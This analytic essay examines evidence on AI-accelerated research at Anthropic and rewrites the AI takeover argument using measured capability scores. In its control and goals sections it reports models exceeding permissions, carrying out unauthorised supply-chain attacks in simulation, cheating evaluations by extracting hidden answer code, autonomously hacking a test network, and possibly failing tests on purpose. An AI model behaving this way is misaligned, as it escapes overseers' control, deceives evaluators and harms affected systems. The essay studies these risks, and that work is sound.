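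A mixture of the two explanations is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with other trend lines, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the model, changes the figure to 1.69. The index points to faster progress either way, but whether the pace has doubled depends on whether Mythos is treated as a separate jump or as part of the slope.

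### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Cotra thinks, from reading METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic has met the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic has come close to saying the same. Its public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research considerably, but not yet doubling the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic then wrote in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

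The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, and finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The choice of baseline could affect the ratio as much as the recent scores do. The policy compares today's pace with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past, while METR compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the company had once sustained a pace 20% above that average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

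Results from other companies give some reason to worry about this. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. The record on Epoch AI's public index likewise rose only about 1.3 times as fast in the past year as in the period before. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

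### Who or what sped it up

An index can start rising faster for many reasons. The public ECI's rate of increase nearly doubled in April 2024, which Epoch AI links to the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. If the policy had only its first condition, a change in training methods like this one could have triggered it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the new acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its rough guess is 80%. If contributions simply add up, AI alone would have raised the pace to

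1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times the old rate

and other factors supplied the rest. Hiring is an obvious candidate. Of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes, two mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully by itself, although staff saw early signs of this. For the most part, then, AI was helping people do research.

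Readers have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up. METR could state its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material, but it warns that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

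METR has also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. It could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, and one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### From a doubled slope to a tenfold speed-up of research

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, because their work is only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra estimates how much more:

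| What speeds up | Required speed-up | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | 2 times | The measured doubling is real and mostly due to AI |
| Improvements in algorithms | 2–3 times | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate |
| Research labour, at first | 4–9 times | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally |
| Research labour, today | About 10 times | New ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up |

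The calculation treats capability as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Let *a* be the old growth rate of the gains from algorithms and *f* that of training compute, so the total is *a* + *f*. To double the total while *f* stays the same, algorithms must now improve at the rate

2(*a* + *f*) − *f* = 2*a* + *f*, which is 2 + *f*/*a* times their old rate

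The answer is 3 if algorithms and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole doubling. This step also assumes that a steady rise on the AECI corresponds to steady exponential growth in effective compute. The study that introduced the ECI found such a relation for its own index, but only roughly.

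The next step is about how researchers find better algorithms. They need working time to think of ideas and write code, and they need computing power to test the ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on several inputs, and gives both inputs equal weight:

research output = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Under this formula, four times the labour gives only twice the output if experiment compute stays the same. Labour must therefore increase by the square of any speed-up in algorithms, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour.

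Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power offset the loss of easy ideas and kept the pace steady. To keep up a doubled pace, the help from AI has to keep growing, so the figure should be higher after several months than at the start. Cotra suggests about 10 and calls it very uncertain.

In Cotra's picture, a tenfold speed-up means each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

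### How much depends on the exponent

The weight of 0.5 on labour is the assumption that matters most. If we write *λ* for that weight, a doubling of output needs 2^(1/*λ*) times the labour:

| Weight on labour (*λ*) | Labour speed-up needed for a doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.19 | About 40 times |

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested the first weight, which Kwa (2026) uses. The last follows from Anthropic's estimate from the spring that a doubling would need roughly a 40-fold uplift. An observer who sees the same doubled slope could therefore conclude that researchers work three and a half times as fast or forty times as fast, and couldn't tell from the index which is right.

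In July, Kwa estimated the speedup from code output instead of the index. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI did not help with anything else, the same type of formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, overall research would have sped up by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. If AI also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, this rises to about 1.9.

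That is very close to METR's figure, but Kwa lists several reasons why eight times as much code may be less valuable than it seems. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is 2.5.

Cotra notes that the estimate of 10 matches reports from Anthropic's staff, who describe an average speed-up of about 12 times from the company's best internal model. Those reports come from informal emoji polls, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. People often misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

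### Whether it compounds

Cotra's larger worry is that better models will speed up research further, which will produce still better models sooner. If nothing obstructs this, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its report, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

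Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts a trend closer to a straight line. It argues that AI models become central to developing their successors, but that friction builds up at every stage, and that adding more agents and computing power to a problem brings more repetition and waste. Cotra's own model allows for this. Because ideas get harder to find, even keeping progress at a constant doubled pace requires ever more help from AI, and progress accelerates only if each new model adds more than enough help to offset the growing difficulty.

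A year of index data is too short to distinguish a one-time speedup from a compounding one, even though compounding would bend the line upwards. Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year. If the pace jumps to 1.9 times that and stays there, the index gains 28.5 points in a year. It gains the same amount if the pace climbs evenly from the old rate to 2.8 times the old rate. After six months, the steady path has gained 14.3 points and the accelerating path 10.9. That gap of 3.4 points is the largest during the year, and it is smaller than the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview alone departed from its trend. Yet by the end of the year, research is running at 1.9 times its old speed on the steady path and at 2.8 times and rising on the accelerating one.

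dprkay's guess is between the two, with a pace of about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate only recently. It comes with a warning that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

### What Anthropic thinks such measures can do

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies slow AI development by agreeing on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three problems with basing limits on loss.

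oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them. Loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Kaplan supports the first point with AECI scores:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI |
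|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest capability score. Three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

This is a good argument for an index if a company wants to know how capable its models are. But an index shares the second weakness. Anthropic chooses the benchmarks in the AECI and can choose where to put the break in the trend, and both choices affect whether the pace appears to have doubled. The existing benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so Anthropic will have to keep adding new ones.

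Kaplan also proposes using the index alongside other measures. Anthropic wants to combine a measure of general capability with measures of how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent capability gains. In Cotra's calculation, that makes *f*/*a* small and moves the required speed-up of labour towards the lower end of the range, about 4.

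In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three quantities that bear more directly on the cause of a speedup: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. If AI's share of the research rose before each increase in pace, for example, that would be much better evidence of a feedback loop than a steeper line on an index. Independent checks of these quantities are only beginning. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

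## The risk argument with a measured score in place of intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, showed how to argue for an intelligence explosion without assuming that there is such a thing as intelligence. The argument then needs two capacities. The first, *G*, is self-amplifying, meaning that a system with more *G* can create systems with more *G*, in at least the same proportion. The second, *H*, is something people care about, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or take over the world. Most capacities like *H* are not self-amplifying, so they will explode only if they rise along with one that is.

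If humans can create systems with more *G* than they have, and if enough *G* always brings more *H*, then both will grow far beyond human levels unless something prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible *G* and some specific reasoning ability as a possible *H*, but gives no test for either. The ECI and METR's time horizon are now candidates for *G*.

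### Could a score be self-amplifying?

Chalmers also gives a formal definition. Let *G*(*x*) be the score of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest score of any system that *x* could create. For *G* to be self-amplifying, humans must be able to create something that scores higher than they do. And for any two systems *a* and *b* in the line of successors, with *a* ahead,

*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*)

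So a builder that is twice as good must be able to build something at least twice as good.

The ECI does not fit this formula as it stands, because its zero is arbitrary. A score of 174 is 1.03 times a score of 169, but if Epoch AI subtracted 150 from every score, the ratio would be 24 to 19, or 1.26. A condition on differences avoids the problem:

*C*′(*a*) − *C*′(*b*) ≥ *C*(*a*) − *C*(*b*)

Now a builder that is one point better must be able to build a successor that is at least one point better. This condition doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is or how large a point is. A time horizon has a true zero, so the original formula works for it. If the horizon keeps doubling with every 4.5 points of ECI, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies, the condition on ECI points and the condition on the time horizon are equivalent.

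The condition can easily fail. If a model scoring 174 can build one scoring 182, which can build one scoring 186, and the gain keeps halving, then every model is better than its builder but none reaches 190. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers also concedes that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled version, perhaps its logarithm, on which the argument fails. This is less damaging than it sounds, because rescaling can change whether the inequality holds but not which machines anyone can build. If the line of successors ends before reaching a machine that could take over a data centre, changing the scale doesn't alter that.

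The time horizon is closer to programming ability than the ECI, which also covers skills that contribute little to building AI. Lee's breakdown by subject shows that this affects comparisons of the leading models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

More importantly, neither score measures *G*′, the best system that a given AI could build. People can observe how fast companies improve their models with AI's help, but that pace also depends on human researchers and computing power.

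### The argument written out twice

With the ECI in place of "intelligence", the argument runs:

1. The best ECI score will keep rising, well past today's 174. (Growth)
2. Above some score, AI systems will raise the score of their successors by themselves. (Feedback)
3. Above some score, an AI system could escape human control. (Control)
4. An AI system with such a score could have goals that are disastrous for people. (Goals)
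5. So there is a serious risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.

With a time horizon, it runs:

1. The longest 50% time horizon on software tasks will keep growing, well past today's working week. (Growth)
2. Above some horizon, AI systems will do all the work of developing successors with longer horizons. (Feedback)
3. Above some horizon, an AI system could escape human control. (Control)
4. An AI system with such a horizon could have goals that are disastrous for people. (Goals)
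5. So there is a serious risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.

Nobody has established the scores to which the feedback and control premises refer, and the two need not be the same. If an AI could escape control at a lower score than it needs to improve itself, the argument works without the feedback premise, because human developers could bring AI to the dangerous level on their own. Feedback would then affect only how much warning people get.

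In both versions, only the growth premise is about the score alone. The other premises connect the score to something that neither Epoch AI nor METR measures, so each needs a bridge premise.

### Growth

The best support for this premise is the measures' record over several years. The best ECI score has lately risen by somewhere between 13 and 20 points a year. If that continues, it will go from 174 to 200 in 1.3 to 2 years, or in four years if the pace falls to half the lower figure. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, is a 50-fold increase in length, or 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, and a little over three years at the original pace of one every seven months.

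The bridge premise is that whatever has driven the trend will keep driving it up to the levels that matter. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions behind the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion, including Chalmers's, lack support. A straight line on a chart is not a reason to expect the trend to continue. A defender can reply that the growth premise in these two versions does not assume an explosion, only that the score will eventually reach those levels, which even a sharp slowdown would only delay.

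Another practical difficulty is that AI may keep improving after it reaches the top scores on existing tests. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A plateau in the ECI might therefore mean either that AI had stopped improving or that nobody had written harder tests in time.

### Feedback

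For this premise, the scores offer a way to detect feedback once it happens, as Anthropic tries to do with its own index. The bridge premise is the inequality above, that an AI one point better can build a successor at least one point better, or that an AI with twice the horizon can build a successor with at least twice the horizon.

One reason for doubt is that building AI takes abilities that the scores barely reflect, such as choosing which problem to work on and judging whether a surprising result is real. Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee. If even the highest-scoring models cannot yet do the job of a researcher who studies AI, it is hard to say what score would show that a model could replace a team that builds it.

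But the premise is about some score that AI has yet to reach, and a shortfall at 174 is not evidence of one at 200. Chalmers's definition also doesn't require AI to work alone. If AI models and a shrinking group of people can together build better models, and each better model adds more to the partnership, progress can become self-reinforcing while people are still involved. So the words "by themselves" in the ECI version are stronger than the argument needs. It remains uncertain whether each gain is enough to produce the next one. Chalmers defends that assumption by pointing out that small differences in human ability have made large differences in what people design. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but Turing's advantage over an average person isn't measured in points on any index.

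### Control: do general scores predict dangerous abilities?

Chalmers requires only that *G* "loosely track" *H*, meaning that for every level of *H*, there is some score above which all systems of the relevant type exceed that level. For control, the bridge premise is that above some score, every AI of the kind people are building has the abilities it would need to escape their control. Those abilities probably include breaking into computers, deceiving overseers, obtaining money and hardware, and planning against people who are trying to stop it.

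In 2024, the evidence for such a link looked strong. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, computed a general capability score for 26 chat models from twelve ordinary benchmarks. They then compared it with the models' results on tests that developers were using to measure safety. One of these, WMDP, tests for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The general score had a correlation of 0.88 with knowledge of dangerous biology, 0.81 with dangerous chemistry and 0.86 with cyberattacks. (The published figures are negative because they count ignorance of these subjects as safe.)

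The ordinary benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. If a single factor explained that, a typical benchmark would correlate with the factor at about √0.675, or 0.82. WMDP's correlation with general capability was about the same, so models that were more capable in general also tended to score higher on its questions about weapons.

But a model can know about an attack without being able to carry it out, and the control premise depends on what models can do. The premise also concerns models near the top of the scale, whereas the 26 models ranged from very weak ones to the best open models of the time.

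The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test closer to what the premise requires. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and had the models attack the network without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed before a technical fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

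Lee gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four points is about three months of progress at the pace Epoch AI estimated for the period after April 2024. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two models at 53 and 47 in September. Astra scores higher on both indices, but neither gap suggests a change from never doing something to always doing it.

Under the ECI's equation, the result is surprising even if luck widened the gap. Suppose that Astra was lucky and its true success rate is 76%, while Sol was unlucky and its true rate is 22%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, each result would have had a chance of about one in twenty. For a four-point lead to produce even this smaller gap, the slope *α* would have to be about 0.6, nearly three times ARC-AGI's 0.21.

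Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on other hacking tests. The last column of this table gives the slope that the ECI's equation would need to explain each difference with a four-point lead:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Slope needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 0.59 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 0.22 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 0.28 |
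| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 0.34 |

FrontierCyber tests attacks on real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Sol scored 14% on the easy challenges. Extrapolating from that score with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's gives a prediction of 27% for Astra, which actually scored 63%.

The indices correctly predicted which model would be better at hacking, but badly underestimated the difference. OpenAI may have improved hacking, or the skills behind it, faster than the other skills the ECI measures. The measured ECI gap may also be too small. If the true gap were eight points, every slope in the table would be half as large. This is also only one pair of models, and it attracts attention because the contrast is so sharp.

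A third explanation is that an attack has many steps that all have to work, so a small gain in reliability per step greatly raises the success rate, as it does on METR's longer tasks. Even if a general score tracked reliability on single steps perfectly, the ability that matters for control would still seem to appear suddenly.

This supports the claim that there is *some* score above which AI can do things that nobody can easily contain. But it also makes that score very hard to identify until a model has passed it. A company that waited for a large rise in the ECI before testing would have missed the change between Sol and Astra.

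The time-horizon version of the argument can use a narrower premise to connect the score to risk. The AI Security Institute estimates horizons for hacking tasks, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the results. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and newer models then beat the faster projection too. A horizon on hacking tasks is better evidence about hacking than a horizon on software in general, but anyone who relies on it is no longer using a single measure of capability.

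### A year of software work and no skill with people

An extreme case makes it easier to judge how far a time horizon can support the control premise. A hypothetical system has a horizon of one working year on software tasks, so it succeeds half the time at jobs that would take a skilled engineer twelve months, such as writing an operating system or redesigning a training program. But it has no skill at persuasion and cannot plan against an opponent. It never takes into account that a security team will react to what it does.

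Such a system would do very well on METR's suite, where no task involves competing with another agent. If it tried to escape, it could probably break into many computers, because exploiting a flaw in a program does not require outwitting an opponent. Zero Energy had no active defenders either. The system would have more trouble once somebody noticed, because it would not have expected its operators to cut off its access and could not talk an employee into restoring it.

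Chalmers anticipates the reply that *G* only has to track the capacity to *create* systems with *H*. An AI with a year-long software horizon might be able to train another AI that persuades and strategises well. This is a good reply, but creating the second system takes more than software skill. Training a leading model requires a great deal of computing power, and to do it in secret the first AI would have to anticipate what the computers' owners will notice, which it cannot do. The reply works best if people ask for the second system, as companies regularly do when they use AI to develop AI.

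A defender might also say that nobody is going to build a model this lopsided. Such an extreme gap is unlikely, because language models learn from text in which people argue, bargain and deceive as well as write code, and scores on most text tests rise together. Milder gaps do exist, such as the much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight. The thought experiment therefore doesn't refute the control premise, but it shows that a long software horizon implies danger only if developers keep producing models whose other abilities grow alongside it. That is a prediction about the AI industry, which data on software tasks can't confirm.

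An AI system that is very good at manipulating people but can barely write a program would have a short time horizon, yet it might be more dangerous than one that programs well but manipulates poorly.

### Goals: what the scores leave out

The goals premise is the easiest to defend when "intelligence" means a score. It requires only that a model could have both a high score and harmful goals, and nothing in how either metric is calculated rules that out. A benchmark records whether a model got the right answer, not what it would do if it had the power to choose its own tasks.

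The 2024 data provide some evidence that a model can have moral knowledge without behaving well. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between general capability and scores on ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations. But more capable models did worse on tests of behaviour. The correlation was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures used to measure power-seeking and harm, and −0.67 for sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer. These results fit Häggström's claim that a system can reason well about ethics without adopting ethical goals. The evidence is weak, because a habit of flattery is very different from a final goal, and the models were small by today's standards.

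In more recent results, misbehaviour does not consistently rise or fall as scores increase. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when they face a hard or impossible task. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the higher-scoring GPT-6 Astra in none. However, the AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

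A model's behaviour can also distort its score. METR (2026) tried to measure a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes makes the model look more capable than counting them as failures. A system that wanted to appear weak could lower its score by failing on purpose. So even if capability and goals are independent, as in the orthogonality thesis, a test may not be able to measure one without interference from the other.

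However, the premise that AI systems "could have disastrous goals" is too weak to establish a serious risk. The bridge premise has to add that systems above the control threshold are reasonably *likely* to have such goals and to pursue them hard enough to matter. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) questions both parts.

Grace distinguishes AI systems by how hard they pursue their goals. Some would maximise a quantity everywhere and always, while others would merely tend to bring a result about. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might plan and forecast well without ever considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains to increase sales. Grace also argues that an AI's goals need not match one's own values exactly to be tolerable, because human values differ too. An AI that learns values from many examples might come close enough, just as image generators that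 learn from photographs almost never produce a face without a nose.

The time horizon has a slight advantage over the ECI here. A system must pursue an aim through many setbacks to finish a week-long task, so a long horizon is evidence of limited goal-directed behaviour. Sol's overstepping in 48% of cases suggests that such persistence can lead a system to exceed the limits people set. But persistence within one assigned task is far less than the unlimited ambition that worries writers on AI risk, and neither score distinguishes between the two.

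### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two AI systems both score 200 on the ECI, and their results match on every benchmark. When they reach the limit of what they have permission to do, the first stops and asks, while the second looks for a way around the limit. Most benchmarks set no such limits, so this difference doesn't affect the scores. Only the second system is dangerous, and nobody could tell from the index which one it is.

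Models with equal scores can have other differences that matter for risk. Artificial Analysis scores both GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra at 57, but Sol costs about 15% as much per task, so the same money could run six to seven times as many copies of it. Their scores also give no reason to expect that only one of them could break into Zero Energy, but given the contrast between Astra and the older Sol, it would be rash to assume without running the test that both could.

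Even two copies of one model, with the same weights and the same score, can have very different chances of causing harm. One might run in a sealed test environment and the other with the passwords to a company's servers. Safeguards can differ too, and the AI Security Institute stresses that its results come from models without their safeguards and do not show what the public versions would do.

This does not count against the goals premise, which asserts exactly this kind of independence. It does affect how the conclusion follows. Put roughly,

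risk = P(able to escape) × P(harmful goals, if able) × P(opportunity, if able and harmful)

A higher score is evidence for a larger first term, but the second term may shrink if developers also get better at shaping models' goals. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of models raises the chance of being able to escape from 10% to 50%, while the chance of harmful goals falls from 10% to 1%. If opportunity stays the same, the risk halves despite the higher score. If the chance of harmful goals had stayed at 10%, the risk would be five times its previous level. Inferring a higher risk from a higher score alone therefore means assuming that safety work will not keep up, which may well be true but needs separate evidence.

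### Does the equivocation disappear or move?

Both versions of the argument avoid the fault that Müller and Cannon found in the original, because the score means the same thing in every premise.

The fault returns as soon as someone shortens the argument. People rarely say "ECI score". Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* presents the number as a single *capability* scale, and from there it is easy to argue like this:

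1. The capability of the best AI models is rising fast.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could escape human control.
3. So AI may soon be able to escape human control.

In the first line, "capability" means results on a collection of benchmarks, while in the second it means something like the power to get one's way against opposition. The first line is well supported and the second is close to true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow from them because "capability" changes meaning between the two, as "light" does in the feather argument.

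So measurement removes the equivocation only when the argument's bridge premises are written out. Otherwise the equivocation moves into the word "capability", where it is probably harder to notice because a number seems to have settled what the word means. Writing out the premises is still progress, because it replaces an ambiguous argument, which cannot be tested, with claims that can be. Tests may show, for example, that the claim "models scoring above 165 can break into hardened networks" is false.

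Part of Müller and Cannon's dilemma also survives in a new form. The less a score implies about a system, the easier it is to combine with any goal, but the less reason there is to think that the system could escape control. A chess rating is the extreme case. A broader index that included persuasion, strategy and insight into other minds could strengthen the control premise. But a critic could then ask, as Müller and Cannon did of general intelligence, whether a system with all of those abilities would also reflect on its goals. That question is at least a fair one for the broad index, though it hardly arises for the ECI. The gap in 2024 between moral knowledge and behaviour suggests that a system that did reflect on its goals need not act on its conclusions.

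A single score also ranks models that Häggström's rule leaves unranked, since the rule places one model above another only if it does no worse in any respect. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol overall but did worse on GDPval-AA v2, a test based on work from 44 occupations. Häggström's rule therefore places neither model above the other. The index places Astra higher because of how its builders weighted the tests, so "any level of capability", when measured by the index, also depends on those weights.

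### Is a dependable correlation enough?

A defender can object that this standard is too demanding for an argument about risk. Insurers charge young drivers more without a theory of what causes each crash. Similarly, if high scores reliably go with dangerous abilities, it hardly matters whether "capability" is one thing or whether an imaginary system would break the pattern, because people should worry about the systems that companies actually build.

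The reply is sound in principle, and it fits Chalmers's approach, which needs the link to hold only within some type of system. How much it achieves depends on how far apart the systems are in general capability. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between general capability and knowledge of cyberattacks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was about 1.2 standard deviations more capable than the 8-billion version. If the scatter around the trend follows a bell curve, the general score correctly predicts which model knows more about cyberattacks about 92% of the time for a gap that large. Mixtral 8x22B was only about 0.1 standard deviations ahead of the larger Llama, and for a gap that small the prediction is right about 54% of the time, little better than chance.

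The correlation is therefore dependable for comparing generations of models, but of little use for deciding whether this month's release is more dangerous than last month's. It can justify requiring specific tests for hacking, deception and persuasion for any model that clearly outscores its predecessors, because a false alarm would only lead to some unnecessary testing. It would be a poor reason to skip those tests for a model that had gained only four points.

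The correlation between a model's score and its dangerous capabilities also depends on what developers do. Ren and colleagues mention unlearning, a technique that removes hazardous knowledge from a trained model. If it works, a model can have a high score and little dangerous knowledge. Conversely, a company that trains a model heavily on security work can make it more dangerous than other models with the same score. Either choice weakens the correlation, so one that held among the models of 2024 may not hold among those of 2028.

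The insurance comparison fails at the argument's conclusion, because insurers have records of millions of crashes and nobody has a record of AI systems permanently escaping human control. A score can therefore correlate only with stand-ins such as Zero Energy. To infer a risk of catastrophe from the stand-ins, a defender needs a reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond anything yet observed. Epoch AI's "deep" world, in which one ability underlies every kind of task, would provide such a reason. In the "contingent" world, dangerous abilities rise with the score only as long as developers have reason to train both. They have reason to train hacking, because the same skills find and fix flaws in software that customers pay for. It is much less clear that anyone has a commercial reason to train a model to outwit the people supervising it.
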